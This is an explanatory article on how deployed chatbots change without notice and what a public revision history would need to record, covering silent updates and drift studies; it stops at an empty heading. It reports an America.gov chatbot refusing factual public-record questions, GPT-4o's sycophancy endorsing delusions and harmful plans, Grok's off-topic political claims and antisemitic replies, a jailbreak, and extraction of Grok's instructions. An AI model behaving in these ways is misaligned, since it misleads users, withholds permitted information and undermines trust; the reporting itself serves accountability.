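# Public revision histories for changes in deployed chatbots

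## What would a chatbot's revision history record?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini runs on computers that a company controls, so the company can change it at any time without users installing anything. A user may ask the same question in March and in April, get two different answers, and have no way to look up what happened in between. A *revision history* is a complete, dated record of versions in which a reader can compare any two. Wikipedia keeps one for each of its articles. For chatbots, only fragments of such a record are public. The *provider*, the company or body that runs a chatbot and can change it, usually publishes a dated list of product changes and a document about each new model. Anthropic also publishes some of the standing instructions it gives Claude.

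An encyclopedia article is a text that editors can store and compare, whereas several components produce a chatbot's answers when someone asks a question. The provider can change each component separately.

### The parts of a deployed chatbot

A chatbot is built around a model, a program that takes in text and continues it. Training sets the *model weights*, the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds. To produce an answer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), the software picks a token, and the cycle repeats. To get different weights, a provider has to train the model further or train a new one.

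In a chat app, the model receives other text along with the user's question. The *system prompt*, which comes before the question, contains standing instructions that the provider writes in ordinary language. According to Anthropic's documentation page *System prompts*, Claude's prompt supplies recent information, such as the names of current products, and encourages habits such as discussing topics factually. The provider can edit the prompt without further training of the model. With *retrieval*, the software also looks up documents or web pages and gives the model passages from them along with the question.

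*Safety filters*, which engineers also call classifiers, check what goes into the model and what comes out. They can block a question or an answer, and at Anthropic, a triggered filter can also lead the company to insert a warning into the conversation. Safeguards can differ while the model stays the same. According to the product notes in Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 system prompts* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 share one underlying model, but Fable has additional safety measures for biology and cybersecurity.

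A provider with several models may also use a *router*, which decides which model handles a request. New routing rules can send the same question to a different model than before, and users would find this hard to notice. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that offer models through an API, the interface that programs use to send requests, as opposed to the chat window that people use. None of the nine disclosed in its responses how it had routed a request.

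The remaining components, the serving software and the chips it runs on, can also affect a chatbot's replies. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. The order depends partly on the hardware and partly on batching, which means processing many users' requests together. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), drawing on work at Thinking Machines Lab, attributes much of the variation that users see to batching, because the software may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes.

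Rounding differences can change a chatbot's answer when two tokens are nearly tied. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four small open models under twelve combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size, with the software always picking the most probable token. In one pair of answers to the same question, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in the first run, but "have" led by a hundredth of a percentage point in the second, and the answers diverged from that word on. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of the worst-affected model had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the twelve settings, although its weights stayed the same. The two models that do not write out long chains of reasoning varied by less than 2 points, and using 32-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic removed the spread on that test for all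 four models. Large commercial models may behave better or worse, but a record of every change to weights and prompts would still omit this source of variation.

Abraham and Bucknall sort the changes that a provider can make after release into three layers:

- **Model layer:** changes to the weights, through further training, distillation (training one model to imitate another) or quantization (storing the weights at lower precision to save memory and computation).
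- **System layer:** changes to system prompts, classifiers, retrieval, the tools a model can use, routing, the computation allowed for each answer, and the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens.
- **Surface layer:** differences between the chat app and the API, and the replacement of one model by another in the middle of a conversation.

Anthropic's prompt edits create a difference at the surface layer because they apply in its apps but not in its API. A researcher who tested Claude only through the API would never encounter them. The scheme fits changes that providers make deliberately, but it has no obvious place for a shift in batch size or a stranger's edit to a web page that the chatbot later retrieves.

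### Snapshots and aliases

A revision history needs a name for each version, and providers use two kinds of name. One identifies a *snapshot*, which is a fixed version of a model, and is meant never to point to anything else. The other, an *alias*, stays the same while the provider changes which snapshot it points to.

Snapshot names and aliases can look alike. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* lists "claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929" as a snapshot and "claude-sonnet-4-5" as an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that version. Anthropic dropped the dates with the next generation, so "claude-sonnet-4-6" is a snapshot even though it has the same form as the older alias.

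OpenAI offers developers an alias, "chat-latest", that follows the model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists updates to the alias on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October 2026, and calls it a "snapshot". In July 2026, OpenAI's reference page for the alias, *Chat Latest*, said that snapshots let developers "lock in a specific version of the model", but the only identifier it listed was "chat-latest". A developer who wanted to compare the July version with the May version therefore could not request the May version by name.

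A snapshot also keeps only part of a chatbot constant. Anthropic promises that the weights behind an identifier stay the same, but warns that the request router, the safety classifiers and the logic for picking tokens can change, occasionally causing minor differences in behavior. Other changes around a model matter more. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fixed an image-encoding fault that had degraded image understanding in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and it advised customers who send images to run their evaluations again. The model names did not change. An entry in a revision history would therefore have to identify the snapshot, the prompt, the filters, the routing rules and any other components used with the model that day.

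### One question, four routes to a new answer

If a chatbot answers "Who is the president?" differently on two dates, the difference could come from training, the system prompt, retrieval or a filter.

Anthropic has used both of the first two. Its system prompt for Claude Opus 4.6, dated 5 February 2026, includes a line saying that Donald Trump is the current president and took office on 20 January 2025. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) explains in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* why a model might need this reminder. It had learned little about the period and knew that Trump had falsely claimed to win the 2020 election, so it denied that he was president. The prompt for the next model, Opus 4.7, dated 16 April in Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026), has no such line. Anthropic gives the knowledge cutoff, the date past which a model cannot answer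 reliably, as May 2025 for Opus 4.6 and January 2026 for Opus 4.7, so newer training presumably made the line unnecessary.

Less has been published about retrieval. In the Opus 4.6 prompt, Anthropic instructs the chatbot to give its latest information about officeholders, note that it may be outdated, and point the user to web search. When search is on, the answer can depend on the page the search finds, which its editors can change without the provider's knowledge. Anthropic does not publish the different versions of the system prompt that it uses in chats with web search on.

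A filter can remove a chatbot's answer altogether. Android Authority's *Censorship* (2025) reported that in March 2025 Google's Gemini would not name the president of the United States or of Germany, while ChatGPT answered every political question in the same test. A filter, training, or a line in the system prompt could each explain the refusals, and testers cannot tell which it was just by talking to the chatbot.

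Each route would leave a different trace in a record of changes:

| Route | What changes | What the user sees | What a record could hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| New training | The weights | A new name | A new snapshot identifier, a date and a later knowledge cutoff, with no line about presidents |
| System prompt | A sentence | A new name | The old and new wording, with a date |
| Retrieval | A web page, often someone else's | A new name, perhaps with a link | Nothing, unless the provider saves the page's address and text |
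| Safety filter | A rule, or a small model that applies one | No name | A new filter version, and the rule itself if the provider publishes it |

A reader could quickly understand the entry for the system prompt. Comparing the old and new weights would be much harder, because they are billions of numbers, and no single number represents the president.

### Factual and behavioral changes

A *factual* change alters what the chatbot claims about the world. A *behavioral* change affects how it deals with people and requests: its tone, what it refuses, and how readily it agrees with the user.

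Anthropic made both kinds of change to Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026 by editing its system prompt, while the model's weights, according to the company, stayed fixed. In February the prompt described Opus 4.6 as Anthropic's most advanced model. By 30 October it placed the model in an earlier generation and listed newer ones, and on 9 November Anthropic replaced Claude Fable 5.1 in that list with Fable 5.2. A user who asks for the newest Claude model should therefore get a new fact. By October Anthropic had also added a rule about over-the-counter medicine for children, though nothing about the medicine had changed. Under this rule, if the chatbot cannot find the product's label through web search, it must not give a dose from memory and must refer the parent to the label's dosing chart, a pharmacist or the child's doctor.

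The two kinds sometimes overlap. A chatbot that refuses to name the president makes no false claim, but the user still doesn't learn who the president is. And if a provider makes a chatbot more agreeable, it may start to endorse users' mistakes, so a change in manner can lead to factual errors.

An entry for a behavioral change needs more evidence than an entry for a factual one. Putting the old name beside the new one shows a factual change well, and a reader can check whether each name is correct. A behavioral change is a shift in how a chatbot tends to respond, so two answers may misrepresent it. In Android Authority's test, one Gemini model at first ignored some questions about stereotypes, then answered them after two or three repetitions. Someone who saved only one response could have recorded either a refusal or an answer from the same chatbot.

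### Causes and effects

A revision history could list what the provider altered (a *record of causes*) or which answers came out differently (a *record of effects*). For a Wikipedia article the two are the same, because the edit is the change that readers see. For a chatbot they differ, and nobody can work out either one from the other.

Willison's comparison of two Claude prompts shows how hard it is to predict a chatbot's answers from a change to its prompt. His *diff*, a display of exactly what differs between two versions, showed that the sentence about President Trump disappeared between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic probably removed it because the newer model no longer needed it, but a reader with only the diff might expect the newer chatbot to be less sure who the president is. Anthropic also removed an instruction to avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward",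 and Willison presumes that the new model had stopped overusing them. In both cases, the answers may well have stayed the same even though the prompt changed. A very small cause can also have a large effect, as with the rounding errors that Yuan and colleagues measured. No one has a method for working out a chatbot's answers from its weights and prompt without putting the questions to it.

Inferring causes from effects is no easier. Abraham and Bucknall write that when a service's behavior shifts under a stable name, outsiders cannot directly tell whether the provider changed the model or something around it. Anthropic tells customers who notice such a shift on a fixed identifier that an update to the serving infrastructure is "the most likely cause". Sometimes the provider has changed nothing, and the difference comes from a new batch size or a revised web page. A record of effects also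 covers only the questions someone thought to ask. A tester who asked a hundred questions about politics, for example, would not have noticed the new rule on children's medicine.

### What makes an update silent

Most of what providers now publish describes the causes. A *changelog*, or release notes, is a provider's dated public list of changes. A *model card* is a document published with a model that describes its abilities, tests and risks; longer ones are called system cards. Model cards also report some effects as test results, but these usually summarize many answers in one score.

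Abraham and Bucknall define a *silent update* as a change to a deployed system that materially affects what users experience and that the provider does not publicly disclose. An unannounced edit to a safety classifier or a routing policy counts, even if the model's weights stay the same. An update that keeps the product's name is not silent if the provider announces it, as OpenAI (2026) did in ChatGPT's release notes when it updated GPT-5.5 Instant under the same name on 28 May.

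When scoring providers, though, Abraham and Bucknall use a stricter test that requires a disclosure to link the change to a specific named version and an effective date. OpenAI's changelog entry of 7 October 2026 for "chat-latest" has a date but names no fixed snapshot and does not describe how answers changed. OpenAI therefore disclosed the update under the general definition but arguably remained silent under the stricter test.

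## How have chatbots been changed without notice?

The public usually learns of a silent update when somebody notices odd answers. In three cases from 2025, the provider later said what had changed: the weights of OpenAI's GPT-4o, the system prompt of xAI's Grok, and the serving software behind Anthropic's Claude. In September 2026, the US government's chatbot started declining questions within hours of its launch, and the White House did not explain why when reporters asked.

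### America.gov: refusals that nobody explained

The White House launched America.gov on 29 September 2026 as a single entry point to federal services. For now it is a chatbot that answers questions and links to official pages. Stan (2026) reports in *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* that the White House's National Design Studio built the site and the General Services Administration (GSA) runs it. The chatbot uses Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok, and its answers draw on about 29,000 government websites.

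Weissert (2026), in *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*, reports that the Associated Press (AP) tested the chatbot at once and got answers that contradicted President Trump. Asked about the 2020 election, which Trump falsely claims to have won, the chatbot replied that official federal sources do not show that widespread fraud changed the outcome. It attributed recent warming largely to human greenhouse-gas emissions, and it cited the 22nd Amendment when asked whether Trump could run again in 2028. AP asked about the election again while Trump was still speaking at the launch event, and the chatbot replied that it couldn't answer "political questions". It gave the same refusal when AP asked whether Trump had been impeached or convicted of felonies, both of which are matters of public record.

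The clearest before-and-after comparison comes from *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), an AFP report published by The Straits Times. AFP asked the chatbot on Tuesday and again on Wednesday whether there had been widespread voter fraud in 2020. On Tuesday, it answered that official assessments "did not find fraud at a scale that changed the outcome". On Wednesday, it answered, "I do not provide political commentary or analysis of past elections."

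Raw Story's *Trump chatbot reprogrammed to stop contradicting his lies* (2026) reports that CNN fact-checker Daniel Dale found a wider change. On Tuesday the chatbot told Dale that the certified electoral vote was 306 to 232 for Joe Biden. It also corrected Trump's claims about grocery prices, investment and South Korea's payments toward US troops. On Wednesday it declined to answer the election question and one about inflation, and Dale wrote that the same had happened on "numerous other topics".

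The refusals came and went, however. Legum (2026), in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, describes a refusal on Tuesday afternoon that had lifted by the evening. Lotz (2026), in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, found that colleagues at Axios in different states were getting different answers on Wednesday morning. Put in order, the reports look like this:

| Time | Questions answered | Questions declined |
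|---|---|---|
| Tuesday morning | The 2020 election (Weissert); grocery prices (Legum) | The 2020 election, later in the launch event (Weissert) |
| Tuesday afternoon | | Grocery prices (Legum) |
| Tuesday evening | Questions like the one on grocery prices (Legum) | |
| Wednesday morning | The 2020 winner, asked from Arkansas (Lotz) | The 2020 winner, asked by Lotz and by an editor in New Jersey (Lotz); the election and inflation (Raw Story) |
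| Wednesday, hour not reported | Inflation under Biden (The Straits Times) | Fraud in the 2020 election (The Straits Times) |
| Wednesday, late afternoon | The 2020 winner (Lotz) | |

David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the federal personnel office, gave Lotz several innocent explanations. A factual question about a charged subject may be close to the limit of what the model treats as too political, so each reply depends on chance. Gemini and Grok may also handle the same question differently, and the site may store an answer and reuse it for up to two hours.

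None of these fits the whole sequence well. Stored answers could explain why two people got different replies at the same moment, but they could not produce the first refusal, and the mixed replies continued for more than a day. Chance, or a switch between the two models, could produce mixed replies at any time. But AP saw the election answer turn into a refusal during a single speech and got the same refusal on two related subjects, which looks more like a new rule than chance. The source websites are an unlikely cause because the chatbot cited a limit on its subject matter rather than a lack of information. A change to the system prompt or a filter is therefore the most likely explanation. A broadly worded ban on politics in either one would also explain why the chatbot stopped giving official price statistics.

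The White House neither confirmed nor denied that anyone had altered the chatbot. On Tuesday an unnamed official told Dale that America.gov "will continue to be updated" with features and accurate information, according to Raw Story's *White House says new AI chatbot will be 'updated'* (2026). The official added that the president and his administration "have been clear about issues surrounding the 2020 election". The White House gave Axios a similar statement the next day. The GSA did not immediately answer Lotz's questions about the site's guardrails. The chatbot replied that it could not share its internal instructions.

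Some headlines went further than the evidence. Fortune's headline on AP's story said the White House had made the chatbot stop answering, but AP's text reports only that the answers changed. AFP said it was unclear whether the administration had adjusted any settings, and Dale wrote that it "appears" to have done so. If someone did add a rule on Tuesday and remove it on Wednesday, this was a silent update in Abraham and Bucknall's sense. A dated copy of the system prompt and filter rules would have shown within minutes whether this happened.

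### GPT-4o: new weights that flattered users

In the spring of 2025, GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. OpenAI began releasing a new version of the model on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) reported a post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying the company had "improved both intelligence and personality". The Decoder (2025) reported on 26 April that, according to OpenAI, the update changed when the model saves memories, improved its science and mathematics, and steered conversations toward "productive results". It added that "as usual" there was no official changelog. These descriptions gave users no reason to expect a more flattering chatbot.

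Users soon complained that ChatGPT was praising almost any idea. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports of the chatbot endorsing delusions and destructive plans. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. Researchers call this tendency to please the user *sycophancy*.

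By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. Late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. A revision history would need at least three entries for those five days, all under the name GPT-4o: new weights, a new prompt, and the old weights again. Someone who compared only the versions from before and after those days might have found no difference.

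OpenAI traced the fault to training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to prompts, reward signals score them, and training makes highly rated kinds of response more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes favor answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believed that the new signal, together with changes concerning memory and fresher data, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that the combination may have made the model more sycophantic.

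Before release, the update looked fine in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and a small group of users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. Some of the company's expert testers reported that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive test results, and later called this "the wrong call". This is a problem for the idea that providers could document changes by publishing their own test scores, because readers would have seen an improvement if OpenAI had attached its results to a public entry on 25 April.

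OpenAI published two accounts. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared on 29 April. In it, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and planned better training, more user testing before release and more user control over the chatbot's personality, but did not commit to announcing future changes. Willison (2025), in *2nd May 2025*, recalled calling the first post "relatively thin" and compared the second to a good postmortem, the report engineers write after an outage.

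In the second account, of 2 May, OpenAI admitted that it had not proactively announced the update because it expected the change to be "fairly subtle", and that its release notes had said too little about what was different. It promised to communicate updates to the models in ChatGPT, "whether 'subtle' or not", and to explain the known limitations of each. Near the end of the post, however, it promised only to try to communicate even subtle changes that can meaningfully alter how people interact with ChatGPT. This later wording would let OpenAI decide which updates mattered enough to announce, instead of requiring it to announce them all, even though it had just misjudged one. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* have since described at least one change of style, in May 2026, though a single entry cannot show whether the company announced all such changes.

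OpenAI did not establish how much each training change had contributed, and neither post compared old and new answers to the same questions. According to Neowin, the April version was available at release only in ChatGPT, not through the API. Once OpenAI withdrew it from the app, researchers therefore had no evident way to ask it further questions. The remaining evidence is mostly screenshots from users.

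### Grok: three changes to the instructions

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, runs as an app and as an account on the social network X that replies when users tag it. xAI has said that in early 2025, one employee acting alone could change Grok's system prompt.

In February 2025, users who got Grok 3 to show its instructions found a line telling it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed on X that the line was real. He wrote that an employee had added it without asking for approval, and that the company had reversed the change once users pointed it out.

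The second case began on 14 May 2025, when Grok's account on X started bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts on unrelated subjects, including baseball. The next day, xAI said that someone had made an unauthorized change to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. The company did not name the person. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where programmers share files and can look up earlier versions. It also promised a review step that employees could not bypass and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

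Musk sometimes announced that changes were coming. According to The Daily Beast's *Trump brutally fact checked by Truth Social's new AI tool*, he publicly promised several adjustments after Grok gave answers he disagreed with, such as naming misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilization. On 4 July 2025 he wrote that xAI had improved Grok significantly and that users should notice a difference. He did not say what had changed, so his followers knew about the update but could not check an answer against it.

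This time the prompt was public, and within days readers found a new instruction in it that Grok should not shy away from politically incorrect claims as long as they were well substantiated. On 8 July, Grok's account on X posted antisemitic replies and praised Hitler. xAI took down posts and deleted the instruction, and many observers concluded that it had caused the behavior.

In an apology on 12 July, xAI instead attributed the replies to an update to code that fed the bot on X and was separate from the underlying model. It said that for about 16 hours, obsolete code had left the bot prone to echoing the posts it was replying to, including extremist ones. xAI quoted several instructions that it held responsible. They did not include the line that readers had singled out, but they did include one to match the tone of the post and another not to fear offending people who are politically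 correct.

If xAI's account is right, the public blamed the wrong sentence when it read the published prompt. The account may be wrong or incomplete, since the deleted line and the instructions xAI quoted push in a similar direction and could have worked together. Outsiders could not separate their effects, because that would have required running the bot with each set of instructions in turn. Because of the May promise, they could see one possible cause in the prompt, but not what else was reaching the model.

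### Claude: faults in the serving software

In August 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude complained that its answers had got worse. Many suspected that the company had quietly switched to a weaker model or was using less computation at busy times. On 17 September, in *A postmortem of three recent issues*, Anthropic denied ever reducing quality because of demand or server load and blamed three overlapping bugs in the systems that run the model.

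The first began on 5 August, when Anthropic's software sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a version that could handle much longer texts. At first this affected about 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread traffic over its servers made the error far more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. A user's requests tended to return to the same kind of server, so some people had repeated trouble while others had none. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

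The other two faults began in late August and affected the step where the software picks the next token. A wrong setting on some servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so a user who asked a question in English might get a few Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer. An update to the token-picking code also exposed an error in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips. This error sometimes made the software overlook the most probable token.

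None of the three faults involved new weights or a new prompt, so a record of only those two would have shown no change to Claude Sonnet 4 in August. Anthropic did not intend the faults and did not know their effect, so it could not have announced that effect in advance. But it could have logged the events that triggered the faults, such as the traffic change of 29 August, and the date of each. Someone investigating complaints would then have had a short list of possible causes.

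Anthropic took about six weeks from the first fault to publish an explanation. It wrote that the early complaints had been hard to distinguish from the usual ones. Its tests did not detect the problems users described, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also restricted which conversations its engineers could read. Each fault produced different symptoms on different hardware, so the reports seemed to contradict one another. The company promised to run more sensitive tests continuously on the systems that serve customers. Users still could not find out whether a particular bad answer from August had come from a faulty server.

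### Who noticed, and when

In nearly all these cases, people outside the company reported the problem. OpenAI's staff were monitoring the April update and reacted within days, but even they relied partly on user feedback. Sometimes an outside organization finds the problem by running a test. In November 2026, NPR reported on a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, in which about one in four of Copilot's October answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated. Microsoft responded that it had improved Copilot's election answers. Voters cannot tell from this response which answers were wrong, when the correction took effect, or whether the advice they received in October is still valid. To let them check, Microsoft would have to publish a dated entry with the old and new answers.

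How quickly the providers explained these changes varied widely. xAI gave an explanation a day after the South Africa replies began. OpenAI published its first post four days after it finished releasing the GPT-4o update, and a fuller one three days later. Anthropic's explanation took six weeks. Three providers are too few to establish a pattern, but the explanations came sooner when the problem was easier to notice. Grok posted its strange replies in public, where thousands of people could see that they had nothing to do with the question. ChatGPT's flattery appeared in private conversations, but it was blatant enough that users shared it. Claude's slightly worse answers looked like ordinary bad answers, and no single user could tell that others were getting them too.

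Known cases are therefore a poor guide to how often chatbots change without notice. In these cases, the effect was bizarre, offensive or politically charged, or lasted long enough for complaints to accumulate. An update that made a chatbot slightly more willing to recommend one medicine over another could affect far more people than the Grok incident without giving any of them a reason to take a screenshot. Outsiders would probably need systematic, repeated testing to find it.

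Chance also played a part in the America.gov case. AP could show a change because its reporters had asked about the election before the refusals began and then asked again. If the chatbot had declined political questions from launch, the refusals would have looked to them like ordinary caution on a government website.

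## How much do answers change from one version to the next?

Researchers measure how much a chatbot's answers usually change by asking it the same questions on two or more dates and comparing the answers. They call the difference *behavioral drift*.

Press coverage often confuses two kinds of study. Some researchers test a single model name repeatedly, looking for changes that the name doesn't reflect. Others compare versions that the provider released separately, expecting some change and measuring its size. Users' impressions that a chatbot has got worse are weaker evidence than either kind of study, because most users compare today's answer with their memory of an old one.

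### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two models behind ChatGPT at the time. ChatGPT users saw the same two names in both months, but in OpenAI's API the snapshots were separate, dated versions. The paper therefore measures the difference between known versions, not a hidden change.

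The first edition of the paper became famous for one result. When the researchers asked GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime (divisible only by 1 and itself), it was right 97.6% of the time in March and 2.4% in June, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported.

In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) objected that all 500 numbers were prime. On such a test, a model could get a perfect score by always answering "prime", or zero by always answering "composite" (not prime), without doing any arithmetic. They therefore gave the models 500 composite numbers. The March version of GPT-4 almost always called these prime too, while the June version almost always called them composite. They argued that GPT-4 had never really checked the numbers, and that its default answer had changed rather than its ability.

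Their objection rests on a distinction between capability, what a model can do if prompted well, and behavior, what it does with a particular prompt. A model gets its capabilities mostly from pre-training, the long and expensive first stage of training. Its behavior depends heavily on fine-tuning, a cheaper stage that providers repeat regularly. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore expect behavior to change a lot between versions of one model while capabilities stay about the same.

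In October 2023, Chen and colleagues published a revised paper with a new test of 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy now fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The paper also breaks the answers down by type of number, which gives these rates:

| Snapshot | Primes it called prime | Composites it called composite |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 97.6% | 70.4% |
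| GPT-4, June | 2.4% | 99.8% |
| GPT-3.5, March | 14.8% | 84.4% |
| GPT-3.5, June | 86.8% | 65.6% |

The June row for GPT-4 supports Narayanan and Kapoor's account. The model answered "composite" to nearly everything, which would score about 50% on a balanced test. The March row is harder to reconcile with their account, because the model recognized 70% of the composites, and a model that always guessed "prime" would have recognized none.

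The two teams had chosen different composites, though. Narayanan and Kapoor used products of two primes and left out any number with a factor below 30, so that the last digit would not reveal the answer. Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about two thirds of which are even or end in 5. A solver who looked only at the last digit could have come close to GPT-4's March score. The revised test shows that the March version did more than repeat a default answer, but not that it could recognize primes in general. In one answer printed in the paper, GPT-4 wrote that 4,323 is not divisible by 3, although it is 3 times 1,441.

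Both sides agree that the most visible change was that GPT-4 stopped writing out its steps when the prompt told it to think step by step. Its answers averaged 638 characters in March and about four in June, just enough for a yes or no. In March, writing out the steps raised its accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%. In June, its accuracy was about 51% with or without the instruction.

### Scores that hide or exaggerate a change

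The revised paper covers eight tasks. Prime numbers are one, and these are the others:

| Task | Questions | GPT-4, March to June | GPT-3.5, March to June |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing exam, correct | 340 | 86.6% to 82.1% | 54.3% to 54.7% |
| Counting "happy numbers", a digit puzzle, correct | 500 | 83.6% to 35.2% | 30.6% to 48.2% |
| Questions that need several Wikipedia lookups, correct | 7,405 | 1.2% to 37.8% | 22.8% to 14.0% |
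| Visual puzzles, correct | 467 | 24.6% to 27.2% | 10.9% to 14.3% |
| Program code that runs as delivered | 50 | 52.0% to 10.0% | 22.0% to 2.0% |
| Opinion-poll questions answered | 1,506 | 97.6% to 22.1% | 94.3% to 96.7% |
| Sensitive questions answered | 100 | 21.0% to 5.0% | 2.0% to 8.0% |

Several of the largest changes were in the format of the answers. GPT-4 seemed to get much worse at writing code, with the share of its programs that ran falling from 52% to 10%, because the June version put formatting marks around the code that a chat window would use for display. When the researchers removed everything that was not code, the share of programs that passed rose between versions, from 52% to 70%. In a separate test, they asked for a yes or no in square brackets, and GPT-4's compliance fell from 99.5% to 0.5% because the June version capitalized the word inside the brackets. A person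 reading the answers would hardly have noticed this change, but it would have broken a program that expected the old format.

The medical exam comes closest to a test of facts, and the change in its score understates how many answers changed. GPT-4's accuracy fell by only 4.5 percentage points, or about 15 of the 340 questions, but 12.2% of its answers, or about 41, were different. The June version corrected some old mistakes and made new ones, which partly cancelled out in the score.

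The results on opinions and sensitive questions are purely behavioral. One poll question was whether the United States will be more or less important in the world in 30 years. In March GPT-4 chose "less important", and in June it replied that the question was subjective and that it had no personal opinions. With a popular *jailbreak*, a prompt written to get around a model's refusals, it answered 78% of the sensitive questions in March and 31% in June. Its refusals also got shorter. In March it often explained why a request was offensive, and in June it just apologized and declined.

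OpenAI has replaced both models many times since, so none of these percentages describes a current chatbot.

### The same version, asked twice

GPT-3.5 still answered the opinion poll in June, but 27% of its opinions had changed since March. To see how much of that could be chance, Chen and colleagues ran each version twice. The two runs differed on 2.8% of the questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. These figures are the *noise floor*, or how much answers differ when someone asks the same version the same question again. A change of 27% is about four times the higher figure, so chance cannot explain most of it.

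The two rates apply only to GPT-3.5 on multiple-choice questions, with little randomness in how it picked tokens. Answers would probably vary more if they were longer or generated at the default settings. Few researchers have measured even this much. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls these rates the closest published counterpart to his own check for noise, and notes that none of the drift studies he reviews gives the smallest change it could have detected.

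Small changes are common. *ChatLog* (2023) describes a project that sent the same 1,000 questions three times a day to the alias "gpt-3.5-turbo". According to Chen and colleagues, most of the changes the project found on common benchmarks were below 5%. Chen and colleagues found larger changes in their own study, which may be partly because several of their tasks depend on whether the model follows a formatting instruction.

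### ChatGPT-5 under one name

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) reports the most striking case of a chatbot's behavior changing while its name stayed the same. The study tested whether ChatGPT encourages delusions and conspiracy theories in long conversations. Another model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user. It opened with one of 14 prompts, such as one saying that snippets of overheard conversation seemed to be answering the user's thoughts, and continued for 20 turns. Graders marked each of ChatGPT's replies for four negative behaviors (flattery, escalation, treating a delusion as true, and harmful advice) and four positive ones (disagreeing, calming things down, changing the subject, and suggesting outside help). They rated the strength of each behavior from 1 to 3.

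In early October 2025 the team ran these conversations through "gpt-5-chat-latest", an alias for whichever GPT-5 snapshot ChatGPT was using. The developer of the SpiralBench benchmark had run the same 14 prompts through the same alias in mid-August, shortly after GPT-5 came out. In August the model showed about ten times as much negative behavior as positive. In October the ratio was roughly reversed.

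Fourteen conversations per date is a small sample, and the paper reports no second run of the same version to show how much scores vary by chance. Each reply also influences the rest of the conversation, so a small difference can grow over 20 turns. Still, a change in the grading or in the simulated user should also have affected GPT-4o, whose scores stayed roughly the same between August and October. GPT-5's behavior therefore very likely did change.

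The size of the change is less certain, because the tenfold ratios come from grading by another version of GPT-5. Research assistants who graded the October conversations gave average scores per turn of 5.05 for positive behavior and 1.95 for negative, a ratio of less than three to one. The two assistants agreed with each other only moderately.

Kirgis and colleagues do not identify the update responsible, so it may or may not have been silent. Either way, a developer who tested the alias in August and relied on the result in October would have been badly wrong about how it behaved.

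The team also ran the conversations in the ChatGPT app, where assistants copied in each message by hand. GPT-4o scored 12.70 for negative behavior through the API and 7.40 in the app, and it suggested outside help about 40 times as often in the app. GPT-5 scored slightly lower through the API (1.95) than in the app (2.26). OpenAI had described both API aliases as matching the models in ChatGPT. A record built from API tests alone could therefore have made GPT-4o look worse, and GPT-5 slightly better, than they were in the app.

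The app results also give a fair comparison of two announced versions. Negative behavior fell by about two thirds from GPT-4o to GPT-5, from 7.40 to 2.26, and flattery fell by half. Both versions suggested outside help at about the same rate, but GPT-4o did so mostly in the first few turns and then less and less, whereas GPT-5 did so more as the conversation went on. Late suggestions may matter more for someone sliding into a delusion, and a record with one average per version would not have shown this difference in timing.

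### Political answers during an election

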